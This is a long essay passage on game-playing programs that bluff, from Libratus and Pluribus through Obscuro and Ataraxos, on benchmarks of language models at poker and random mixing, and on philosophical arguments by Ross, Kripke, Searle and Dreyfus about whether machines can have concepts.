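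Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon tried the two-player no-limit game that April. Their program, Claudico, played Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les at a casino in Pittsburgh. *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Walters and Watts, 2015) described Polk as widely considered the world's best player of the game. Each of the four played 20,000 hands with duplicate cards. Live Science reported that the humans won more chips over the 80,000 hands, but the difference was not statistically significant, so again nobody could be sure that they were better. Sandholm guessed that a program would surpass the best humans in one to five years.

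Two programs beat professionals at the same game within about two years. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program of that name that played 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016, in matches of 3,000 hands. It won by 492 mbb/hand, where professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The program looks only a limited distance ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the situations it reaches, so it doesn't need a strategy for the entire game in advance.

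Libratus, from Sandholm's group, beat top specialists in 2017 over 20 days and 120,000 hands, in a match with a $200,000 prize pool. It used no neural network, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. Before the match, it computed an overall strategy through self-play, using a version of the regret method that samples parts of the game because the whole is far too large to go through. During a hand, it worked out a more precise strategy for the situation it was in. The professionals tried to find its weak spots, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), the program used the bet sizes they had chosen most each day to decide where its strategy needed more detail.

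*AI Finds A Way* (2026) records that expert players had thought computers were still far from a real threat in games with bluffing. Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Sandholm, remembered that the poker world was surprised and shocked, especially by how the program played. It tended to "overbet", which means betting much more than people usually would for the size of the pot. Overbetting is sometimes good strategy because a caller has to risk more to win the same pot, so the bettor can include more bluffs for each strong hand before calling becomes worthwhile. Libratus thus won against opponents whose approach to bluffing differed from its own.

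DeepStack and Libratus needed only an approximate strategy to beat their human opponents. They did not solve no-limit hold'em, so their success was compatible with Bowling's forecast.

Pluribus, another program by Brown and Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. *SpinGPT* (2025) adds that one top professional finished roughly even. Pluribus's win answers a good part of Rubin's objection, and it needed more than the theory behind Kuhn's game. Von Neumann's guarantee applies to two-player games in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. With six players, someone can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose because of what the other five do. Pluribus combined self-play with search during the hand, but its makers had no theorem showing that this would be enough, so the evidence that it plays well with six players comes from its games.

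### Fog of War chess

A hold'em player can have only 1,326 different pairs of private cards, and a program can consider all of them, but some games have far more possible combinations of hidden information.

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. A million or more positions may be consistent with what a player knows. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) describe Obscuro, a program they built for this game, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. Obscuro won 97 and lost 3 of 100 completed games against players of various strengths. It then played twenty games over two days against the player ranked first on chess.com, the main website for the game, and won 16 and lost 4. The human had a night to study the first ten games. If the two had been equally strong, a result that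 lopsided would happen about once in 85 matches.

The difficulty, as with Holmes and Moriarty, is that each player has to consider what the other thinks they think. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions that look completely different but are connected by nine levels of such reasoning. Earlier methods would have had to take all of these connections into account. Obscuro drops a position from consideration if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position is not the real one. In theory, a discarded position may still matter to the best strategy, but in practice this shortcut usually works.

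Obscuro samples a few hundred of the remaining positions and builds a tree of possible continuations. It scores them with the evaluation function of Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, and runs a descendant of the regret method to find an approximate equilibrium. Some older programs for chess variants with hidden pieces assumed that the opponent could see everything, which made bluffing pointless. Obscuro bluffs because its calculation allows for what the opponent does not know.

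The stricter mechanistic reading of bluffing requires a bluffer to represent what the opponent believes. Obscuro partly meets this requirement, because it keeps track of positions that the opponent may think are real. It has no detailed picture of a particular person's mind, but requiring one would probably also exclude many bluffs by people who know nothing about their opponents.

Obscuro also needs less randomness than one might expect from equilibrium theory. It randomises among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that this is safe. In 1,000 games, the normal version scored about 70 per cent against one that could mix its moves more freely.

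### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. A player can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. A large industrial research project had spent millions of dollars on computation for the game without reaching the level of the best humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, then trained a program called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars.

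Ataraxos played twenty games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of his fee. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

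Ataraxos trains a neural network through self-play, shifting probability towards decisions that lead to wins, rather than using counterfactual regret minimisation. Early in training, a strong pull towards random play keeps the network from cycling through responses to its own latest strategy. This pull weakens later. A second network estimates which pieces the opponent is hiding. Before each move, the program draws likely arrangements from this network, plays out the candidate moves in each and adjusts its choice. Since the second network learned only from self-play, it effectively estimates what another copy of Ataraxos would be hiding, which was good enough against Niemeijer.

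The same approach worked for Barrage Stratego, which has only eight pieces a side and requires more risk-taking and bluffing. Ataraxos won all four of its fifty-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Good bluffing doesn't seem to depend on one special algorithm, since at least two quite different kinds of self-play produce it.

### One game at a time, and no faces

Each of these programs plays only the games its makers prepared it for, and none is a general-purpose model that learned poker along with many other tasks. Cepheus can't play no-limit hold'em, let alone Stratego. Obscuro depends on an evaluation function that other people developed for ordinary chess. The methods behind Ataraxos also produced strong programs for the card games Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, but Sokota and colleagues had to train new networks for each game.

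Most of these programs also adjust little to their opponents. Cepheus plays the same strategy against a champion and a beginner, so it may win less from the beginner than a good human would. Neller and Lanctot listed as an open problem how to choose the equilibrium strategy that best exploits an opponent's errors.

None of these programs talked to opponents or read their faces. Poker players look for "tells", small signs in someone's expression or behaviour that give away a hand, and some talk to provoke one. In Vancouver, the humans' sunglasses and baggy clothing were useless because Polaris couldn't see them, and Polaris had no face for them to study. The matches, including the one humans won in 2007, therefore tested bluffing only through bets and moves. Someone could reasonably argue that people are still better at bluffing in person, which involves talk and acting, and these results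 wouldn't refute that.

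## How well language models bluff

Developers built and trained Libratus, Obscuro and Ataraxos to play particular games. In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, Silver, a forecaster and poker player, argued that a language model working out a good strategy from text would be a better sign of general intelligence, because nobody designed language models for poker. He thought language models were not close to doing this. When he asked OpenAI's o3 to narrate a hand between eight players, it got "pretty much everything wrong".

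Specialised programs had shown by 2015 that Ayres's claim was false of computers in general, but a similar claim about language models would have been quite reasonable in 2025. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about poker and can explain why a player should bluff, but for several years they played very badly.

### Playing against GTO Wizard

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested language models in March 2026 against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised poker program made by the company they work for. The program plays close to an equilibrium strategy, and in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100; 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand). A strong professional usually wins about 5 bb/100 against ordinary opposition.

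Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. At each decision, it received a description of the hand so far, then chose an action and gave a short reason. It had no calculator or other tools, and no worked examples.

Luck still has a large effect over 5,000 hands, so Provost and colleagues adjusted the results for it. For example, GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100 against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program, before the adjustment. The adjustment first replaces the cards GTO Wizard AI happened to hold with an average over all the hands it could have held, which lowers GPT-5.4's result to 5.5. It then subtracts 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for GTO Wizard AI's choices that happened to turn out well for GPT-5.4, leaving a loss of 17.8 bb/100.

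| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 |
| A player who always folds | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| A player who acts at random | −284.9 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. The best models three years later lost far less, partly because they could reason at length before acting. GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much without reasoning as with it.

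A loss of 16 bb/100 is large by professional standards, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3 plays worse than people do, because the benchmark has no human players. The professionals who faced DeepStack in 2016 lost 49 bb/100, though to a different program. Slumbot, the best competition program of 2018, lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, which suggests that GPT-5.3 does about as well against this opponent as Slumbot does. These comparisons are rough, but they make it hard to say that language models are still hopeless at poker.

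Some of the remaining mistakes come from misreading the cards rather than from poor strategy, so a model may understand bluffing quite well and still bet badly. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, mostly by misjudging whether two cards had the same suit. GPT-4 sometimes misread the cards too. When the shared cards included three fives, it said that the board showed five of a kind, which is impossible with one deck, and concluded that the hand would probably be a draw.

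### Bets that give the hand away

Provost and colleagues also looked at which hands the models bet. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it re-raised only with the very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold to its re-raises without worrying that it was bluffing. The models seemed to look for the best action for the cards they held. They didn't consider what other hands they might have held in the same situation, so their bets revealed too much.

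A player in Kuhn's game who never bluffs with a jack makes the same mistake, which costs her money only if her opponent notices and adjusts. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit the mistake.

The benchmark therefore measures only some kinds of mistake. A model usually loses chips if it takes an action that a perfect player would never take in that situation, but it loses nothing to an opponent that doesn't adapt if it takes a reasonable action too often or too rarely. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably easy to exploit, so an opponent who studied GPT-5.3 might win much more than 16 bb/100. The benchmark shows that models have become much better at poker, but it is a poor test of whether they bluff at the right rate.

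### Adding rules written by experts

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) showed that the same models lost much less to GTO Wizard AI when they had help. Li and colleagues think the models already know most of the relevant principles but often apply the wrong one. For instance, the pot odds may favour a call while the opponent's earlier bets suggest a fold.

Their scaffold, PokerSkill, handles each decision in several steps:

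1. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, and sorts the situation into categories. There are 23 classes of hand and about 60 patterns of betting.
2. The code selects the advice for that situation from a library that experienced players among the authors wrote.
3. It works out how much more betting the hand can stand. A pair using the highest shared card can usually bet in two rounds, while a middling pair can call in only one or two before it should fold.
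4. It gives the model the advice and a short list of reasonable actions.
5. The model chooses one, and the code checks that it is legal.

Li and colleagues also tested the rules without a language model, by always taking the first action on the list. The results below are in mbb/hand, with one standard error.

| Player | Alone | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
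| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| The rules with no language model | | −132 ± 19 |

One reading is that PokerSkill drew out an ability the models already had. The model's weights were the same with and without it, and only the information and choices the model received changed. GPT-5.5 alone and the rules alone each lost 132, but together they lost 57, so the rules can't account for the whole result. Professionals also spend months memorising charts of which hands to play, and we still credit them with how they play.

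The skill may instead have come from the scaffold, which read the cards, removed most of the bad options and showed the model which weak hands were good for bluffing. The method is "solver-free", as Li and colleagues call it, only during play. A solver is a program that calculates approximate equilibria. The experts had studied solvers for years, and their charts for the first betting round list how often to take each action with each kind of hand. A professional also has to play without the charts.

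The evidence for the first reading is stronger for GPT-5.5 than for Claude. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill beat the rules alone by 75 mbb/hand, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Opus 4.6's advantage was 52 mbb/hand, or about 1.5 standard errors, and Opus 4.7's was smaller, so the two Claude models may have added very little to the rules. The rules alone also chose crudely among the listed actions, so even GPT-5.5's advantage may be partly due to a weak baseline.

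Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the contributions of the rules and the model. One could do so by telling a model its cards and the betting so far, without the advice or the shortened list. If its losses fell to 57, its problem was mostly in reading the situation. Another useful control would choose at random from the list. Until someone runs tests like these, it seems fair to credit GPT-5.5 with some judgement about poker, but not with finding its own bluffs.

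### Can a model bluff one time in three?

Bluffing at the right rate requires choosing the probabilities and then acting on them. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested these two tasks separately on six models in November 2026. Three were commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and three were models that anyone can download and run (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning).

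For the choice of probabilities, he used a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Here is one case, with Row's prize first in each cell:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

The $800 prize makes Top look attractive to Row, but Column can see this and play Right. Suppose Column plays Left with probability *q*. Row then expects 800*q* + 100(1 − *q*) from Top and 100*q* + 200(1 − *q*) from Bottom. These are equal when *q* is 1/8, so at equilibrium Column plays Left only one time in eight. Column's prizes are symmetrical, so Row has to play Top half the time to keep Column indifferent. If the $800 prize fell to $200, Column's strategy would change, but Row should still play Top half the time.

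With the $800 prize, or the same ratio at other stakes, the six models played Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of their replies when they reasoned first. In the 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt from which Foster took the game, 96 per cent of people chose Top, so the models' mistake is not evidence of a weakness peculiar to machines. An opponent can still exploit it, because if Row always plays Top, Column can play Right and earn $200 each time, compared with an average of $150 at equilibrium.

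Each model's choice can be defended on its own. The instructions described a single decision against a stranger and didn't ask for a random choice. At equilibrium both actions are equally good, so a player who will choose only once may as well pick either. Several models reasoned this way. In the replies Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for one action. But thousands of people may use copies of the same model, and if the copies all pick the same action, anyone who has played against a few of them can predict what the next one will do.

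Foster's second task avoids this objection because it has no opponent and no prizes. He told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other the rest of the time, then asked for a single choice. He repeated this in fresh conversations for nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100.

None of the six models matched the requested probabilities unaided. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, where about 166 were expected. At fifty-fifty, Gemini picked the first letter named in the instruction 35 per cent of the time when that letter came first in the list of options and 67 per cent when it came second. On this evidence, a model that knew Kuhn's solution and tried to bet a jack one time in three would hardly ever bluff.

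A language model produces text by drawing each word, or part of a word, from a set of probabilities. Its choices can still be predictable, probably because once it has reasoned its way to a letter, the final draw is nearly certain to produce that letter. In Foster's tests, reasoning made the choices more predictable, even though it improved GPT-5.4's poker.

Showing the models their previous choices didn't solve the problem either. With a stated probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Independent random choices would produce that result in about 12. The model was filling a quota, as Borel warned that players trying to be unpredictable might, and an opponent could exploit this near the end of each sequence.

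### A random-number tool

Foster reduced the errors in the second task by letting the models call a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. A model told to choose J one time in three could then choose it whenever the number was below 1/3. The average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size.

Language models currently can't randomise well unaided, but this is a weak reason to say they can't bluff, since the specialised poker programs also use random-number generators.

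The tool helped less in matching pennies, where the models had to decide whether to use it. Haiku used it in nearly every game and Luna in 85 per cent of those with the two higher prizes, and both then played close to equilibrium. Gemini always used it when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 38 per cent of games at the highest prize. Gemma 4 used it in only 7 per cent of its games with the two higher prizes.

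To estimate what an opponent could gain, Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best response and the other half to test it. Gemini and the three downloadable models still gave up 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff. He found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna. So two current models with the tool can play this small game about as well as theory allows, though full-sized poker requires them to find far more complicated probabilities.

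### Teaching the right mixture

In forum posts and coaching books, poker players usually explain why a particular bet was right but seldom give the probability with which to make it, such as 30 per cent. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues suggested in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (August 2026) that this is one reason language models mix so badly, and tried to give models the missing information in words.

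The researchers first trained a small decision tree on more than 250 million poker decisions from a solver. To explain a new hand, their method finds another hand that the solver plays differently in the same situation and describes the difference that matters. In one example, a player with a ten and a nine faces a raise on a board of eight, six and five. Models tended to fold because the hand was weak, but the solver never folds it and sometimes raises. The method compares it with a jack and a four, which the solver does fold. The difference is that the ten and nine have better chances of improving.

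Giving eight model configurations a rule cut their average error on each action's probability from 21 percentage points to 10. They also named the solver's most frequent action 76 per cent of the time, up from 57. They did worse when given only the solver's numerical summaries, so the verbal contrast seems to be what helped. In a small version of Liar's Dice, another bluffing game, the method cut the error from about 17 points to about 10.

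These models had even more help than the ones using PokerSkill. The method hides the solver's answer for the hand in question, but it uses solver data about that hand to decide which rule to show. Wang and colleagues say this doesn't make a language model a poker player in its own right. Their result shows that a model can use a good explanation of when to mix, and that the explanation still has to come from outside the model.

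### Tournaments and intended bluffs

Other tests have language models play each other. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported on five days of play among nine chatbots. The winner was o3, the model that had narrated Silver's hand badly. TechRadar said most of the models struggled with bluffing and basic maths, so o3 may only have needed to be steadier than the rest to win. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* tests 17 models over 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. These results can't show how well any of the models would do against a good human.

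In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced a tournament of two-player no-limit poker for the eight highest-ranked models, to be held on the competition website Kaggle from 2 to 4 February 2026. The commentators included Doug Polk, who had played Claudico in 2015. Kaggle also added Werewolf, a game in which a few players lie about who they are and the others try to find them out by talking. This tests bluffing in conversation, which the poker matches did not, although the models are trying to fool only other models.

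In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to measure whether a model meant to bluff. Seven models played 1,000 hands at one table and gave a reason for each action. When a model bet or raised after the first betting round with less than a 35 per cent chance of winning, another language model read the reason and judged whether it showed awareness that the hand was weak.

This addresses the objection that a bluff requires intent. Language models sometimes misread their cards, so some of their apparent bluffs may be accidents, like those of a beginner who mistakes jacks for kings. The judge would catch these if the stated reason mentioned the wrong hand. However, intending to bluff takes more than knowing that the hand is weak. A player may bet a weak hand hoping to improve it, and a written reason may not describe what led the model to bet.

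The bluffing scores are hard to trust. Grok 4 had the highest, 0.83 out of 1, based on six bluffs, though Singla and colleagues set 20 as the minimum for full confidence. The judge model classified all six as intentional, and four succeeded. Part of the score also rises as a model bluffs less often, reaching its maximum if the model never bluffs. Singla and colleagues say they took the judge from a model family that wasn't competing, but they used GPT-5.4 mini while GPT-5.4 was one of the players.

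Grok's six bluffs suggest that a language model can know its hand is weak, say so in private, and bet anyway. Cepheus, which plays from a table of probabilities, bluffs far better, but Grok's behavior is closer to what people ordinarily mean by bluffing.

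## The argument that machines cannot have general concepts

Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have argued about whether animals or machines can have general concepts, such as "triangle" or "weak hand". Some have tried to prove that no machine could have them.

### A picture of a triangle is not the concept

Any triangle you draw has a particular size and particular angles. The concept "triangle" applies to triangles of every size and shape, so it can't be the same thing as the drawing. A mental picture has the same problem. A list of triangles isn't enough either, because a finite list leaves out infinitely many triangles and doesn't specify what its members have in common. If they were all smaller than a dinner plate, you couldn't tell from the list whether a larger one counts.

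In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) gives more examples, mostly from followers of Aristotle and Aquinas. Most people can't picture exactly fifty trees in a row, but they understand "five million trees" as easily as "five trees". Descartes observed that we know the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 10,000, though both look much like a circle when we try to imagine them. Even a complete collection of triangles wouldn't be the concept of a triangle, because "triangle" and "trilateral" (a figure with three sides) cover exactly the same figures but express different concepts, and it takes some geometry to show that they always go together.

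Feser argues that symbols in a brain have the same limits as pictures. If thinking about circles made neurons fire in a circular pattern, the pattern would be one more particular, imperfect circle. This is a good argument against identifying concepts with pictures, but a weaker one against identifying them with rules. "Check for a closed figure with exactly three straight sides" is a particular string of words, but it covers every triangle if something applies it correctly. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a machine can really apply a rule.

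### Locke on animals and Descartes on machines

John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that animals do not form general ideas, and that this separates them from people. His evidence was that animals use no words or other general signs. He allowed that they might reason a little about particular things they had seen, and his claim was not about machines.

Locke also described the general idea of a triangle as neither equilateral nor scalene, but all and none of these at once. George Berkeley replied in 1710 that he could form no such idea, and that if abstraction is what separates people from animals, many people must count as animals. Berkeley thought a particular triangle becomes general when we use it to stand for all the others. A geometer does this by drawing one triangle and proving something about it without relying on its size. If Berkeley was right,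 having a general concept depends on how one uses a particular sign, and it is less obvious that a machine couldn't use a sign that way.

The claim about machines comes from René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined a machine that looked like a person and could utter words, perhaps crying out when touched. He said it could never arrange its words to answer whatever people said to it. It might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, and this would show that it acted only from the arrangement of its parts. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" because it serves on every kind of occasion. A machine would need a special arrangement of parts for each action, and he thought it impossible in practice for one machine to contain enough of them.

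The last step of Descartes's argument is about how much will fit into a machine. Turing's point about universality answers it, since a digital computer needs only a new program for each task. Descartes's conversation test was sensible, but chatbots now give relevant replies to almost anything, even though they still act only from the arrangement of their parts. Showing that chatbots lack concepts therefore requires a different argument.

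### Ross and the machine that cannot add

The philosopher Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, offered an argument that would apply to any physical machine:

1. Some thinking, such as adding, is determinate. There is a fact about exactly which function the thinker is carrying out.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. Therefore, such thinking is not wholly a physical process.

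A computer is wholly physical, so Ross concludes that it never adds. "The machine adds the way puppets walk", he writes. He compares the computer to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it flies. He thinks the argument extends to all thought, but admits that this is harder to show outside mathematics and logic.

To support the second premise, Ross borrows an example that Saul Kripke published in 1982 in a book on Wittgenstein. Kripke invented a function called "quus":

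*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Suppose nobody has ever entered a number as large as 57 into a certain calculator. All its answers so far fit both addition and quus. If we now enter 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, so an answer of 125 would rule out quus. But there will always be a larger number that nobody has entered, and we can define another function that differs from addition only there. Ross suggests one that would differ only at a point beyond the expected life of the universe.

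One response is to look inside the calculator. It adds column by column and carries to the next, and a calculator for quus would need something extra to check whether a number had reached 57. Kripke replies to this kind of response that real machines break and wear out. If a calculator gives 5, we can call this a malfunction only if we already know that it was meant to add. Feser says that we can't learn this from the machine's physical properties and have to ask the programmer.

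An example from electronics partly supports him. Some circuits output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Such a circuit computes "and" if engineers let a high voltage stand for "true", and "or" if they let it stand for "false". But once they connect the circuit to a lock that opens only when two people turn their keys, needing both keys is physically different from needing either. Brian Leftow similarly suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might settle what a person is thinking, even if the brain alone does not. Feser answers that we can treat the whole physical universe as one large machine and ask again whether it is malfunctioning.

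### The same doubt about people

Kripke originally aimed his example at people. Like a calculator, you have added only finitely many numbers, so your past answers fit some function like quus as well as they fit addition. If you say you always meant "plus", Kripke's sceptic asks what you meant by "plus". Recalling a mental image or a sentence that went through your head doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret these too. So if the example shows that calculators don't add, it seems to show that we don't add either, and then Ross can no longer rely on his first premise.

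Ross replies that we cannot accept the view that we only simulate valid reasoning, because it would mean that nobody has ever given a valid argument, including anyone who argues for this view. He also thinks that denying that we add is self-defeating, because we must have a definite thought about what adding is in order to deny that we do it. Feser adds that Kripke's doubts apply to images and sensations, whereas Ross is talking about the intellect, which his tradition has always treated as distinct from both.

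We can reasonably be more confident that people add than that any philosophical argument is sound, but we can agree that people add without accepting Ross's account of what adding requires. He thinks a single act of adding must settle the answer in every possible case. We could instead say that a person adds if she follows the usual procedure and can recognise and correct her mistakes, which seems to be enough for mathematics. Ross also doesn't explain how an immaterial thought could settle infinitely many cases. He infers that it must, since people add and nothing physical could do it. Someone equally sure that people are physical could infer that some physical things add.

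Kripke found a different solution in Wittgenstein. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) describes it as an appeal to public practice and shared standards of correction instead of a private mental fact. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly traces the norms of language to its social function. On this view, a pupil means addition by "plus" if her use of the word fits what the rest of us do and accept as correct. Excluding a machine that takes part in the same practice would then require a further reason.

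Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, objects that other people's nods and puzzled looks need interpreting as much as their words do. He also points out that agreement doesn't make reasoning valid, since many people would accept the fallacious argument "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; therefore it is raining". He is right about this, but our practice also includes ways of convincing people that they have reasoned badly, for example by mentioning that a burst pipe could also have wet the streets.

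Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, concluded that Ross had not established his case. According to Feser, one of Dillard's objections was that Ross confuses what we can know with what is true. Dillard later gave the example of "schmitosis", in which a cell copies its chromosomes as in mitosis for some large number of divisions and then produces completely different ones. Everything cells have done so far fits both processes, but nobody concludes that cells don't really undergo mitosis, or that mitosis isn't physical. Feser says the comparison fails because mitosis has no meaning. However, Ross applies his argument to falling bodies, which have no meaning either. Ross also accepts that benzene rings and similar structures are real and physical, and denies only that they are "pure functions". Perhaps a calculator's procedure for adding is real in the way a benzene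 ring is, and that would be enough for most of what we want from a calculator.

Quus is still useful as a warning about machines that learn from examples. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies it to language models. A model may use a word correctly in situations close to its training data, but this doesn't justify expecting it to keep the same meaning in very different ones. Unlike Ross's claim, this can be investigated by training a model on short sums and giving it longer ones, and by looking for a general carrying procedure inside it. A failure would be evidence about that model and how it learned, and the next design may do better.

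### Searle's room

John Searle's argument is about programs, not about physical things in general. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, sets it out like this:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In other words, rules about the shapes of symbols are not enough to give the symbols meaning.
2. Programs are formal, which means they work only through such rules.
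3. Minds have content. Their thoughts are about something.
4. Therefore, programs are not minds.

Searle developed the argument around a visit to Yale in the late 1970s, where researchers had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story about Jack and Jill, such a program could answer that Jack went up the hill to fetch a pail of water. Some of the researchers claimed that their programs understood the stories.

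To support the first premise, Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing that he sees only as squiggles. He follows a rule book in English to choose which squiggles to hand out in response to the ones that come in. Unknown to him, the incoming papers contain stories and questions about them, and the papers he hands out are answers. With good enough rules, his answers look like those of a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, though he has everything a computer running the same rules as a program would have. If he is right, a program could use the word "triangle" perfectly without having the concept.

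The best-known response is the systems reply. The man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the papers. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not, just as Searle understands English even though no single neuron in his brain does.

Searle answered in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, so that the entire system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that he would be aware of any understanding his memorised rules produced. The rules might produce a second thinker who could discuss the stories in Chinese and knew nothing about Searle. That sounds strange, and defenders of the systems reply haven't shown that it would happen, but Searle's own ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule it out.

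The room's scale also makes our intuitions about it hard to trust. If the program needed a trillion steps for each word and Searle did one every second, a single word would take him over 30,000 years. We have no experience of anyone shuffling that many papers, so our sense that a man shuffling papers obviously doesn't produce understanding may not apply.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't apply to every machine. Searle thought that brains are biological machines that think. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, so a machine might still understand because of something else about how it is built.

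### Bishop on neural networks

Modern neural networks learn from data, without anyone writing them a rule book for Chinese. Bishop argues that this makes no difference, and Searle said his argument covered any simulation of thought by a Turing machine. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. Searle could do these calculations by hand in his room without learning what they were about.

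Bishop supports Searle with the example of a joke. If somebody passes Searle a joke in Chinese, the rules may lead him to give a suitable reply, but he won't find it funny, even if he would have laughed at it in English. This is persuasive if understanding a joke includes feeling amused, which is the experiential reading. It is weaker evidence about whether anything in the system represents triangles or winter days in general. The systems reply also applies, because Searle is only part of the system.

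Bishop also offers evidence from image recognition. In 2012, Peter Norvig of Google described a network trained on unlabelled single frames from ten million YouTube videos. One of its units responded most strongly to cats and another to faces, and Norvig said that the system had "invented these concepts". Within a year, another Google team found that they could make trained networks misclassify pictures by altering the pictures in ways people couldn't see. One network classified an altered picture of a van as an ostrich. In 2018, researchers made a toy turtle that a network classified as a rifle from every viewpoint they tested. Bishop says people aren't fooled because they understand what turtles and vans are.

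These mistakes are good evidence that the networks were not using the concepts Norvig had in mind, or at least that they relied on features that people ignore. But they don't fit very well with the Chinese room, in which the answers are perfect. If Searle is right, a network that never mistook a turtle for a rifle would understand just as little as one that did, so his argument gives no reason to expect mistakes. Bishop also predicts that machines without genuine understanding will not easily transfer knowledge from one subject to another, and he needs separate evidence for that.

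Bishop also objects to how networks represent things. They turn objects into points in a mathematical space, with a measurable distance between any two. Bishop asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" would be. However, distance doesn't require an ordering, just as London is a certain distance from Paris without coming before or after it.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Turing had already considered the idea that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. His example is a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one. If a fault makes both lights appear together, a person might decide to stop, but that could cause some new difficulty later. Turing agreed that rules of conduct can't cover every situation, but he distinguished them from laws of behaviour, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A person can obey these laws without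 knowing them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed a much fuller version in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which is also known for its criticism of the field's forecasts. His argument about understanding goes roughly as follows:

1. To understand a situation, one has to see what is relevant in it.
2. People see this through bodily skill and long familiarity with human life.
3. Explicit rules can't replace this familiarity, because one would need further rules to say when each rule applies, and so on without end.
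4. Therefore, a machine that has only explicit rules cannot understand.

Dreyfus gives the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor usually needs to consider only the horse's age and past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to a plant near the track, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody could list all such facts in advance, but an experienced bettor who hears one of them will see at once that it matters.

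This was a strong objection to the programs of the time, whose makers tried to write down what the machine needed to know. It doesn't apply in the same way to systems that learn. Engineers don't give a language model a list of rules about horses. Its program consists of rules for arithmetic, which are more like Turing's laws of behaviour than advice on how to bet. What the model has learned is spread over its weights, and in that respect it is more like a skill than a rule book.

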